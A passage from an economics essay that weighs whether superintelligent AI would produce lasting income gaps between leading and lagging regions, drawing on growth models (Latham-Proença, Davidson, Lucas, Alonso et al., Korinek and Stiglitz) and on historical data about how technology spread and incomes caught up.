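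In the fade scenario, the AI boost ends and the follower catches up. Suppose, for simplicity, that the boost adds 16 percentage points to annual growth from the first day and lasts 15 years. A follower with a ten-year lag receives it from year 10 to year 25. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's rises to 2.2 after five years and 4.95 after ten. It stays there until year 15, when the leader's boost ends. The follower's boost continues for another ten years, so the ratio falls to 2.2 in year 20 and 1 in year 25.

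The gap closes without any special effort by the delayed economy, but this takes 25 years, so someone who is 50 at the start may not live to see it. Over that period, the economy's income would have been on average about 2.6 times higher without the delay.

For the gap to fade, the follower must also get the whole boost after the leader's has ended. If the leader's growth ended because its industries hit a local limit, such as a shortage of land, the follower might well repeat the leader's path. But if it ended because the leader had used up the world's cheapest minerals, the follower might not be able to, and part of the gap would remain.

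In the singularity, the boost keeps growing, so each ten years of it adds more than the ten before, and the gap between regions keeps widening even if the lag stays the same length. If the boost rose by one percentage point every year, for example, a ten-year lag would produce a ratio of about 12 after 30 years and 90 after 50. Coefficient Giving doesn't try to predict how people in the regions that were behind would be treated in such a world.

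During convergence, poorer regions grow faster than the leading region while the leader is still growing fast. Coefficient Giving thinks this requires growth to come from non-rival ideas, which many regions can use at once, rather than from machines, which have to be bought and shipped.

The economist Robert Lucas (2007), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, modeled growth of this kind. In the model a follower grows at

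μ × (H/h)^θ

where μ is the leader's growth rate, H/h is the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's, and θ measures how strongly knowledge spills over. Lucas found that a θ of about 2/3 fits most countries that were open to trade between 1960 and 2000. If the leader grows at 2%, a country with 30% of its income should grow at about 4.5%.

Under this rule, followers catch up much faster when the frontier grows quickly. Starting from a ratio of five, a follower would need 27 years to halve the ratio if the leader grew at 2%, but only three years if the leader grew at 18%. In the second case, though, the follower would have to grow at more than 50% a year at first. That is close to the 0.59 that Binder's calculation allows for an automated economy in which nobody consumes anything. Ideas might spread that quickly, but a poor country probably couldn't build factories at that rate while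 also feeding its people.

Lucas's rule also failed for Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Malaysia and Thailand, which were open and very poor in 1960 but grew far more slowly than it predicts. Lucas's explanation was that the rule describes the flow of ideas but ignores whether people can absorb them, and most people in these countries worked in traditional farming. Superintelligence might be able to do much of the absorbing itself, although it would still need equipment. This is the best reason to think that convergence would be easier this time.

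### Whether speed alone makes gaps brief

People who expect superintelligence to spread quickly often argue that everything will happen faster, including poorer regions catching up. The model partly supports this argument. The lag is proportional to how long machine costs take to halve, so if costs fall three times as fast, the lag shrinks from 10 years to 3.3. If the boost stays at 16 points, the eventual ratio is only 1.7.

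But whatever makes machine costs fall faster may also make the economy grow faster. If the boost also triples, to 48 points, the ratio is 4.95 again, and the gap reaches its full size after about eight years instead of 25. Faster cost declines narrow the income gap only if they shorten the lag by a larger factor than they raise growth.

Growth in a fully automated economy may be about the same even if robots become cheap sooner. It depends on how much machines produce, how quickly they wear out and how much of the output people invest, and none of these has to change much with the timing. Binder's growth rate of 0.32, which allows for consumption, would mean a boost of about 30 percentage points. With a lag of 3.3 years, that gives a ratio of 2.7, well below the central case despite much faster growth.

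A fast transition at the frontier doesn't always mean a short lag, however. The lag shortens if the frontier automates quickly because machine costs fall quickly, but it stays the same if the cause is that most tasks turn out to be about equally hard, so that machines become good at nearly all of them at once. Superintelligence might involve some of both causes, since a system better than people at every cognitive task would remove many differences in difficulty and also design cheaper robots.

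The model also assumes that machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere. Kokotajlo examined a similar assumption in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which corrects an earlier argument that a leading AI project could keep its lead long enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The earlier argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in years. If all projects keep their discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but stays the same number of years ahead, just as a car that enters a highway ramp three seconds before an identical one gains distance but stays three seconds ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, all the projects speed up together and the lead in years shrinks sharply.

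Progress therefore shortens poor countries' lag only if it is shared. A robot factory that sells to anyone speeds up growth in Malawi as well as the United States, while an AI lab that keeps its best methods to itself speeds up growth only in its own country.

Some of the lag may also have little to do with machine costs. Kokotajlo's objection to Forethought's essay is that ideas leak at human speed. Settling land disputes or persuading a ministry to change its rules may happen at human speed too. If machine costs account for six years of a ten-year lag and processes that people can't hurry account for the other four, costs falling three times as fast would shorten the lag only to six years.

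| Case | Lag (years) | Ratio with a 16-point boost | Ratio with a 48-point boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lag doesn't shrink | 10 | 4.95 | 122 |
| Four years of the lag don't shrink | 6 | 2.61 | 17.8 |
| The whole lag shrinks to a third | 3.3 | 1.70 | 4.95 |

So a faster transition can produce either a smaller gap or a much larger one, depending on a few years of delay that seem unimportant at today's growth rates. AI could shorten some of these human processes too, for example by drafting a land register or training electricians. Large profits would also give people a reason to hurry, but Latham-Proença notes that this helps only where incentives are the obstacle. It does little for a country that lacks electricity or foreign currency, or must wait while machine makers serve richer customers.

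### What trade and ownership would change

The two economies in Latham-Proença's model don't trade, borrow or receive foreign investment. Trade could help a delayed region, because a booming frontier would import more. Coefficient Giving expects this effect to be limited. Once robots do factory work, manufacturing becomes more competitive at the frontier, and it's hard to see why Ethiopia's garment industry would do better than it does now. Exports of minerals and energy look more promising, as does tourism, but not every poor country has much to offer in these areas.

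Trade can also affect wages and incomes in opposite directions. *What will AI do to global inequality* applies a standard trade model to a rich North with many skilled workers and a poor South with many unskilled ones. In the model, trade equalizes pay for the same kind of work in both regions, so the North is richer only because more of its workers are skilled. If AI replaces skilled workers, their pay falls towards that of unskilled workers, and average wages in the two regions converge.

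Incomes diverge anyway, because the profits from AI go to its owners. The model assumes that the North owns 80% of the AI. The South would have to own about two-thirds to keep inequality between the regions from rising, but it currently owns a few percent at most. These profits exist only if AI companies have some market power, since competition would otherwise pass most of the benefit on to users.

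This model has no growth and no delay, so it can't show how long a gap would last. But it shows that eliminating the adoption lag wouldn't be enough to equalize incomes. If foreigners owned all of Malawi's robots, most of the profits would leave the country even if the robots arrived on the same day as Seattle's.

Investment could widen a gap as well as narrow it, because a leader can reinvest its gains. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated this kind of competition for RAND and found that early leads erode under some conditions and compound under others.

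### Followers that never finish

The most serious objection to Latham-Proença's model is that it may overstate how fully poorer countries catch up. In the model, even Mali starts along the same curve as the United States after ten years and eventually automates just as much. Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, questioned this in a comment on a draft of the essay, arguing that the obstacles in the model have historically kept many countries from ever completing the transition, rather than delaying it by a fixed time. Electrification and the effective use of computers are still incomplete across much of the world, generations after the technologies arrived.

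Andersen also doubted that the usual way of catching up would keep working. The few countries that reached the frontier used low wages to start exporting, then reinvested their earnings in machinery. If AI automates the low-wage work, poorer countries may have no way to earn the money for their first robots.

Latham-Proença largely agreed, replying in the essay that the assumption of a common endpoint is probably too optimistic, since conflict, weak institutions or a lack of energy could leave poor countries with less automation or slower growth even after the transition. The model could include this by giving poor countries a lower ceiling, but Latham-Proença left it out for simplicity and because it would only strengthen the case for helping them catch up.

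That seems right as an argument for aid, but a lower ceiling also changes how long the gap lasts. If a follower's automation stops at 75% while the frontier reaches 100%, the follower's boost is about six percentage points smaller. In the plateau, the ratio between them would then double roughly every 12 years instead of staying constant. In the fade, a boost that lasted 15 years would leave the follower permanently poorer by a factor of about 2.4, even after the delay no longer had any effect.

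In other models, the follower's pace depends on its own condition. In *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), a country that imports its AI closes a fraction of its remaining distance to the frontier each year. The fraction depends on how fast the technology spreads and on the country's trade openness, foreign investment or ability to absorb new methods. Halving the distance takes about seven years at 10% a year and about 70 years at 1%. A country that can't absorb anything makes no progress. Any other follower starts to benefit immediately, but may take so long to catch up that people would reasonably call the gap permanent.

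Evidence from ordinary times gives Andersen's objection some support. Imam and Temple divided countries into four groups by productivity (how much a country produces with a given amount of labor and capital) relative to the United States, and counted how often they moved between groups over five-year periods. Poor countries seem to acquire machines much faster than they learn to use them well. On average, countries took about 16 years to leave the bottom group for capital per worker, but 44 years for productivity.

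Imam and Temple then asked what AI might do to these waiting times. If it made upward moves more common everywhere, the average time in the bottom productivity group would fall to about 29 years. If it helped mainly the countries that already had better-educated workers, the time would rise to about 59 years, and more than half of all countries would still be in the bottom group after a century. These illustrations are not forecasts, and they assume much smaller changes than superintelligence might bring. A superintelligent system that could run a factory by itself would remove much of the need for local managers to learn how. But a ten-year lag is probably too optimistic for the poorest countries unless the system can run factories in places with poor roads, little credit and frequent power cuts.

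## Growth models in which the leading region keeps pulling away

In Latham-Proença's plateau, the income ratio between the two economies stops rising at about five because both end up growing at the same rate. If growth never stopped accelerating, the ratio would never settle. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could peacefully outgrow the rest of the world in this way, until it produced over 99% of global output. He tentatively concludes that it could, but only with a large effort to stop others from copying its technology.

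### Growth that depends on size

In Binder's automated economy, factories turn output into more robots and computers, which then produce more output. Davidson argues that this loop, together with those that already drive growth, would make growth superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The essay illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the output an economy starts with, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01, economies that start at sizes 2 and 1 develop as follows:

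| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 51 |

In year 50 the larger economy's output would become infinite, so the equation can only describe growth up to some limit.

The smaller economy follows the same path 50 years later. The lag stays constant, and the ratio between the two economies rises only because growth keeps speeding up. A footnote to the Forethought essay gives a more familiar case. If one country's output is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times as large.

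The ratio would then stay at 128 unless growth accelerated again. So a jump to fast but steady growth, like the yearly doubling in Binder's calculation, could open an enormous gap, but the gap would eventually stop widening.

The equation also ties growth to an economy's total output rather than to income per person, so India would outgrow Denmark because its economy is much larger, even though its people are far poorer. But small rich countries haven't grown far more slowly than large ones, presumably because they use ideas and machines from everywhere. Davidson's basic version leaves out trade and copying, which the essay then raises as objections.

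### Trading blocs

Davidson argues that if countries trade freely, the whole trading bloc grows as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it cut itself off and everyone else kept trading, the others would form an economy three times its size. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 3 and 1, the American share would fall from 25% to under 5% in 30 years. A country can therefore outgrow the rest of the world by cutting off trade only if it starts with more than half of world output.

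Davidson doubts that the United States could negotiate a share above half. A country whose share would shrink towards zero without a deal has a weak negotiating position, and the most natural deal would keep everyone's share constant.

A lead in AI might, however, push a country past half of world output. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined, and an eightfold rise in that ratio would give the United States about 72% of the total. The same rise would give China two-thirds. But Britain started from a tiny share and never came close to half, so its history is weak evidence that a country could pass that level. A bloc could do so more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half.

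The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more. In Davidson's example, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, so a country with over half of world output would still have over half afterwards. If its output then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a favorable deal.

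Davidson isn't convinced by this objection, but Davidson's reply assumes that losing trade hurts everyone equally. Suppose a leader with 60% of world output loses two-thirds of its production, while the other countries, which still trade among themselves, lose only one-third of theirs. The leader's share falls to about 43%, and the others now grow faster than it does. Whether the leader could cut itself off and stay ahead depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace.

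### Copying

Davidson finds copying by followers the most persuasive objection and is least certain about it. A follower doesn't have to rediscover what the leader already knows, and it can take apart any robot or chip it manages to buy. American companies would also want to sell their AI to foreign factories.

A company's interests can conflict with its government's. If an American company sells a robot-making process to a German one, both companies gain, and American output rises. But other German companies also learn how the process works, and the seller doesn't bear the resulting loss. Such sales make the United States richer while reducing its share of future world output. A government that wanted its economy to grow faster than the rest of the world would have to forbid them, or charge foreign buyers for everything that companies in their country would learn, which would take remarkable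 coordination.

Davidson can imagine two groups restricting trade to outgrow other countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might use obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it control all trade. More plausibly, the United States and its allies might extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Excluding other democracies would be harder to justify, since it would make Americans poorer too.

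In a toy version of Davidson's model, moderate copying between economies slows the divergence a great deal but doesn't stop it. This version changes his equation so that each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus half of the other's. Starting again from sizes 2 and 1, the larger economy is 6.4 times the size of the smaller one when it reaches 100, compared with 51 times when the two share nothing, and the ratio still rises without limit. If each economy benefited fully from the other's output, the ratio would stay at 2. Copying that gets easier as the follower falls further behind, as in Lucas's model, could stop the divergence.

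### The danger of setting a precedent

The last objection is that some members of a successful bloc could go on to outgrow the others. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form a bloc in the first place.

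Davidson thinks this might not deter them. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. A shared ideology could hold a bloc together against outsiders, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. Davidson finds these last two replies the most convincing. The objection still seems more serious for a bloc than for a country, and the argument will probably need a bloc unless AI first lifts one country past half.

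The remaining claim is that a country or bloc could outgrow everyone else if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss, stayed united and blocked copying. This claim concerns membership in the bloc, which may have little to do with wealth. The bloc might include the Philippines and exclude Russia, for example. The equation also does not determine how members would divide the bloc's output, so a poor member could remain poor.

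Davidson also considers a single company, which would find it easier to stay united. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines nine months before a rival caught up. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's in that time. At Davidson's earlier estimate of one doubling a year, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Davidson later added that much faster doubling is more plausible if the company's AI has first improved itself far beyond AGI.

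### Limits to growth and unclaimed resources

Even a country that outgrew the world might not stay ahead. Davidson expects technology to have ultimate limits. When the leader reaches them, it stops growing and the others catch up, much as in the fade scenario. If both economies in the table stopped growing at a size of 100, the larger would reach that size in year 49 and the smaller in year 99. The ratio of their sizes would peak at 51 when the larger stopped, then take another 50 years to fall to 1.

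This assumes that the followers can still get the resources that the leader used. A leader could prevent that by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Davidson mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest unclaimed resources are in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. In *How to make the future better*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, also warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into permanent material superiority this way.

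If the leader had 90% of world output and claimed only the same share of the solar system's energy, it would still have a ninefold advantage over the rest of the world once everyone had the same technology. A leader with 60% of output might be able to claim far more than 60% of the energy if the first to arrive could keep others out, but Davidson doesn't know whether it could. Other countries might anticipate this and resist, though the leader could try to reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

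Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, questioned whether space favors the first mover, because radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data between planets don't obviously help one actor dominate permanently. One commenter guessed that there is so much room for growth on Earth that a leader could gain a decisive advantage before going to space.

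Permanent inequality of this kind need not mean poverty. In the 90% case, the other countries would share a tenth of the Sun's output, about 100 million times the energy that now reaches the whole Earth. They would have reason to worry about the leader's power over them, but little reason to worry about their material standard of living if the leader let them keep their tenth.

### Robots that draw capital to rich countries

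A gap can also widen in models without superexponential growth, blocked copying or delayed adoption. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020), an International Monetary Fund paper, models an advanced and a developing region that get better robots at the same time. "Robots" here includes AI and any other machine that closely replaces labor. The regions differ only in overall productivity, which covers institutions and everything else that lets a region produce more from the same inputs. A roughly fivefold productivity gap makes the advanced region 15 times richer per person.

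Higher wages give firms in the advanced region more reason to use robots. If Z is the number of robots, L the number of workers and w the wage, then

(Z_A/L_A)/(Z_D/L_D) = (w_A/w_D)^σ

where A and D stand for the advanced and developing regions and σ measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages are ten times higher in the advanced region, it uses ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, but a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

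Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both regions. With σ at 3, output in the advanced region eventually rises by about 39%. The developing region gains much less, because robots started as a smaller part of its economy. Before it gains, its output and wages fall for a time, because robots and the buildings and equipment that go with them become so profitable in the advanced region that savings flow there from the developing region.

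The developing region's savers earn interest on what they lend, and its people can eventually consume more than they produce. A government that kept capital at home would avoid most of the early slump but lose almost all of this later benefit.

A single improvement in robots widens the income gap by a limited amount. Output in the developing region also rises in the long run, so the income ratio rises from 15 to somewhere below 21 and stays there. It would keep rising only if robots kept improving.

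Alonso and colleagues also build a version with two goods, in which robots replace only unskilled workers. The developing region specializes in the good that uses more unskilled labor. Better robots make that good cheaper, so the region's exports buy fewer imports, and its output can fall permanently. This is the paper's most pessimistic result, but superintelligence might not produce it. Alonso and colleagues note that the price change would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead.

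The leading region pulls away only if σ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, both regions gain equally. Across 43 countries in 2010, a 1% higher manufacturing wage was associated with about 1.65% more robots per worker, which suggests that σ is above 1 but is not a proper measurement of it. The same data are somewhat encouraging for followers, because middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, mainly because of China.

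A less obvious assumption is that the productivity gap stays the same however good AI becomes. If superintelligence could replace bad managers and work around bad infrastructure, it would remove the only difference between the regions, which is what makes them diverge. Better machines might do little to close a gap caused by war or predatory government. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect that, with the AI they model, differences in growth between advanced and low-income countries will persist even if poorer countries become better prepared and get better access to technology and data.

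Politics may also stop capital from going where it earns most. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models a world in which countries buy AI equipment from each other and investing in a political rival costs more. The higher cost hurts countries that lag in AI more, because they rely on foreign capital and technology to catch up. Blocking capital flows might therefore keep a poor country's savings at home but deprive it of the machines it needs.

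### The falling value of cheap labor

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, study a developing country that has only labor to sell. It exports labor-intensive goods, which rich countries combine with capital to produce

Y = K^α L^(1−α)

Here K is the world's capital, L is its labor, and workers receive the share 1 − α of output. Automation raises α. This makes production more efficient, which tends to raise wages, but it also reduces labor's share, which lowers them. Which effect is larger depends on capital per worker.

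Suppose automation raises α, capital's share of income, from 0.3 to 0.4. With two units of capital per worker, output rises by 7% but wages fall by 8%. With ten units per worker, wages rise by 8%. In the first case, a country whose income comes from exporting labor becomes 8% poorer while the world becomes richer. A government could compensate the losers if they lived in the same country as the winners, but no institution can tax American shareholders to compensate garment workers in Bangladesh.

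These are short-run results. Because automation makes capital more profitable, people accumulate more of it, and this raises wages again. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers end up better off if capital and labor are the only inputs and the return on capital settles back to its old level. But workers can lose permanently if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, because its owners may then take all the gains.

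Countries with many workers and few natural resources are the most likely to lose permanently. A country with the right minerals could do very well. But AI may also reduce the need for natural resources, and Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

They also worry that robots could close off the one development strategy that has worked very well in the past 50 years, which is to export simple manufactured goods. South Korea's advisers once told it to specialize in rice, which it could grow relatively cheaply. It exported simple manufactured goods instead, and other East Asian countries took a similar route. Factories provided jobs, foreign currency and tax revenue, and companies learned from running them how to make more complex products. If robots make simple goods more cheaply in rich countries, a country that is still poor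 can't start this way. This is the problem Andersen raised about how poor countries would pay for their first robots.

Losing this route wouldn't itself make anyone poorer, but existing gaps would last longer. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest using AI to improve farming and services instead. They doubt that knowledge about AI will spread as easily as earlier technology did, because private companies own much of it, whereas governments funded much of the earlier research and made it public. They fear that a few "superstar countries" will collect most of the profits. A superintelligent adviser could teach a company much of what it used to learn by exporting, but couldn't replace the foreign currency that exports brought in.

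### When a temporary lead fixes the rules

A leader might also make a brief lead last by using it to decide how the world works from then on. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, explains this idea in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He thinks such lock-in could fix key features of a society, such as who holds power or which ideology dominates, perhaps for billions of years.

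Many emperors would have liked that, but they died, and new generations wanted different things. Governments could not watch everyone, and droughts and other natural disasters upset their plans. Karnofsky argues that advanced technology could remove all these sources of change. The clearest case is a society of digital people, minds that run as software. They would not have to age, and whoever controls their computers could monitor everything they do. Karnofsky's earlier essay *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* describes software that would reset a whole community to an earlier state if, for example, someone else came to power.

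Competition from outside is harder to remove, because a rival society can still attack, but a temporary lead might be enough to remove it. Karnofsky suggests that being a few months ahead in AI that automates science could amount to being several centuries ahead in technology. The leader could then take control of the whole Earth, leaving no outside rival. But for three months to equal 300 years, research would have to run 1,200 times faster than it does now.

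Lock-in might also happen without a single winner. The major powers could divide up space and promise not to attack each other, or settlements in space might be easy to defend. Karnofsky also notes that a society that stays open can always choose lock-in later, but a few years under rulers who want lock-in might be enough to make it permanent.

For gaps between regions, the content of the rules matters more than how long they last. A leader could permanently forbid other regions from building advanced chips, or permanently guarantee them an equal share of new resources. Karnofsky considers lock-in frightening by default but notes that it could also protect human rights. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that several events with extremely persistent effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including a global concentration of power, the settlement of space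 and the creation of AGI-enforced institutions.

Karnofsky is far from confident in the argument, and the essay's title calls it a weak point. Competition might continue, and people might deliberately build institutions that preserve diversity and change. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a long-lasting ruler of Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That may show that lock-in would not last forever, but a billion years would be effectively permanent for any region the rules disadvantaged.

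### Whether growth would accelerate at all

Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute and elsewhere, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records and about 400 ordinary Americans. In every group, the median respondent expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5% a year. At that rate, a country with a 14-year lead has an economy about 1.4 times as large as its follower's, not 128 times.

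These forecasts are evidence against an early explosion, but weaker evidence about what superintelligence would do. The survey ended in February 2026, and respondents were predicting the most likely course of events, in which people may still do much of the work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) agrees with Latham-Proença's model that growth accelerates once the work still done by people no longer limits it, and adds that physical capital then becomes the bottleneck. A region that could build machines quickly would then have an advantage even over one with equally good AI.

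Davidson's argument depends on this acceleration, and Karnofsky's depends on a similar one in science and technology. The economists' two mechanisms do not require either acceleration, since savings could leave poor countries and robots could replace their garment exports even if American growth stayed at 2.5%. The resulting gaps would be much smaller than Davidson's, and governments would have decades to respond.

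## The historical record of technology spread and income catch-up

Steamships, telephones and computers all came into use in a few rich countries first. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) traces the spread of 25 technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. It finds that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to, but that poor countries have fallen further behind rich ones in how heavily they use them.

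### Separating arrival from intensity of use

Comin and Mestieri start from graphs of how much a country uses a technology relative to the size of its economy, such as telephone lines per dollar of output. On a logarithmic scale, these curves have much the same shape everywhere. If a country gets telephones late, its curve lies further to the right. If it never uses them heavily, its curve lies lower. In simplified form, the curve for a technology invented in year τ is

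ln(use) = a + bt + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the current year, D is the country's adoption lag and a is its intensity of use, while b and c are the same for every country. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens. If c is 1, for example, this term raises use by about 10% a year ten years after arrival, but by only 2% a year after 50 years. Comin and Mestieri can therefore estimate the arrival date from how sharply the curve still bends, and the intensity from its height once it is nearly straight. They also adjust for income, so low intensity doesn't simply mean that a country is poor.

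| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Lag of fast and slow adopters (10th and 90th percentiles) | Average intensity (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58–171 | 83 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 12–114 | 72 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 4–92 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16–71 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6–65 | 27 |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 14–48 | 24 |
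| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11–17 | 55 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3–9 | 47 |
| All 25 technologies | | 42 | 8–82 | 47 |

These lags are measured from the year of invention, so they include the time rich countries took to adopt, and the 42-year average overstates how far followers trail leaders. For the internet, fast and slow adopters were about six years apart. Latham-Proença's ten-year lag for AI starts from differences of this size and adds a few years for less intensive use.

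Adoption lags were shorter for more recent inventions, falling by about 0.8% per year of invention in Western countries and 1.1% elsewhere, so the two groups' lags converged. But with each later year of invention, non-Western countries used a technology about 0.5% less intensively relative to the West, which adds up to about 40% over a century.

Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model to see how much of the income gap the trends could explain. Western countries were about twice as rich as the rest of the world in 1820 and about seven times as rich in 2000.

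| Case | Factor by which the income ratio rose, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Actual incomes | 3.9 |
| Model with both estimated trends | 2.95 |
| Lags shrink, but relative intensity stays at its early level | About 1 |
| Lags stay at their early level, but intensity diverges | 3.5 |

In the model, long lags in adopting technology explain about half of the income divergence in the nineteenth century, while the divergence in the twentieth century comes from differences in how intensively countries used technology. If only the lags had changed, relative incomes in 2000 would have been about the same as in 1820.

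The estimates are less certain than they appear. Comin and Mestieri discarded about a third of their country-technology pairs because the results were implausible or imprecise, and they didn't try to explain why intensity diverged. In slides on an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri (2014) suggested that know-how might be the reason. People learn to use technology productively by using it, and they need that knowledge to absorb the next technology. Countries that industrialized early would therefore have kept learning faster than the rest.

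### Mobile networks and the internet

Digital technologies might break this pattern. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, repeated the analysis for the World Intellectual Property Organization with six more technologies. The averages barely changed, with a lag of 41 years and an intensity of 53% in developing countries. But for 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, they estimated intensities of 110%, 98% and 135%. They take this as a sign that digital technology may narrow the gap.

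Fink and colleagues measure these networks by the number of people who live within reach of a signal, so a farmer near a 4G mast counts even without a phone. For cellphones and the internet, where the data come closer to actual use, they put intensity at about 44%. They could get usable estimates for 2G in only 23 of 110 countries. Their results are good evidence that network coverage now spreads quickly, but they don't show that poor countries use digital technology as heavily as rich ones.

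### Two centuries of incomes

Few poor countries have reliable income records from before 1950. *Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett 1997) therefore estimates the lowest income a country could have had in 1870 from what people need to survive, about $250 per person a year in 1985 prices. On that basis, the richest country's income in 1870 was at most about nine times the poorest's. By 1990 the ratio was about 45. *Technology in the Great Divergence* (Clark and Feenstra 2003) uses different data and estimates that the ratio rose from about 9 in 1910 to about 30 in 1990.

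Studies in the 1990s found that poor countries were generally not catching up with rich ones. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, repeated these tests with 25 more years of data and found a trend towards convergence from about 1990, with poorer countries growing faster on average since 2000. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) date the change to the mid-1990s and attribute it mainly to faster growth in poorer countries, not just slower growth in rich ones.

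Unconditional convergence means that poorer countries grow faster on average, whatever their policies and institutions. Conditional convergence, which economists had found long before 1990, means that poorer countries grow faster than richer countries with similar policies and institutions. Kremer and colleagues show that the difference between the two depends on how much better policies and institutions are in richer countries, multiplied by how much they raise growth.

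Kremer and colleagues found that richer countries still had better policies and institutions, but many of these had become weaker predictors of growth. Investment, education and population growth predicted it about as well as before. When institutions have less effect on growth, poorer countries can catch up faster. Suppose one country is 2.7 times as rich as another, which is one unit on a logarithmic scale, and that the poorer country would grow two percentage points a year faster if both had the same institutions. If the richer country's better institutions add 1.5 points to its growth, the poorer country grows only half a point faster, but if they add half a point, it grows 1.5 points faster.

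Acemoglu and Molina, in *Converging to Converge?*, argue that this result comes from leaving out country fixed effects. A fixed effect lets each country have its own long-run income level, which depends on things economists can't observe. The test then measures whether a country grows faster when its income is below that level. With fixed effects included, they found no major change in convergence and no weakening of the link between institutions and growth.

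Both sides could be partly right, because they are measuring different things. A country could converge to its own long-run level and remain at a tenth of American income forever. The income ratio between rich and poor countries falls when the poor ones grow faster, as they did on average after 2000. But if Acemoglu and Molina are right, there is less reason to think that bad institutions have become a smaller obstacle or that the catch-up will continue. Convergence between countries also doesn't guarantee that their poorest citizens benefit. Pande and Enevoldsen point out in *Growing Pains?* that inequality within countries rose over the same period.

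More recent figures are mixed. In World Bank data that Latham-Proença cites for 2016–2024, income per person grew by about 5.3% a year in China and 1.9% in the United States, but shrank by about 0.3% a year in sub-Saharan Africa and by 1.2% in Nigeria. At those rates, the ratio of American to sub-Saharan African incomes rises by about a fifth in eight years. A decline in one region is compatible with catch-up on average across all countries, but it shows that the catch-up has not included everyone. The standard tests can also obscure how many people benefit, because they usually weight all countries equally, giving China no more weight than Togo.

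### How long catch-up takes

If a country closes a fraction β of the gap in log income between it and the leader each year, the gap halves every ln(2)/β years. Halving this log gap reduces an income ratio of 10 to about 3.2, the square root of 10.

| Convergence rate | Half-life (years) | Ratio after 25 years, starting from 10 | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
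| 1% | 69 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 35 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The traditional estimate for conditional convergence is 2% a year. Most estimates of unconditional convergence since 2000 are below 1%, so even if recent catch-up continued, halving the income gap would typically take longer than most people's working lives.

In Latham-Proença's central case, a ratio that starts at 10 rises to about 44. The ratio would take about 50 years to fall back to 10 at a convergence rate of 1%, or 25 years at 2%. These rates come from a period in which the leading economies grew by about 2% a year. In Lucas's model, followers learn more when the leader grows faster, so faster growth by the leader would also speed up catch-up.

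### The same machines in different countries

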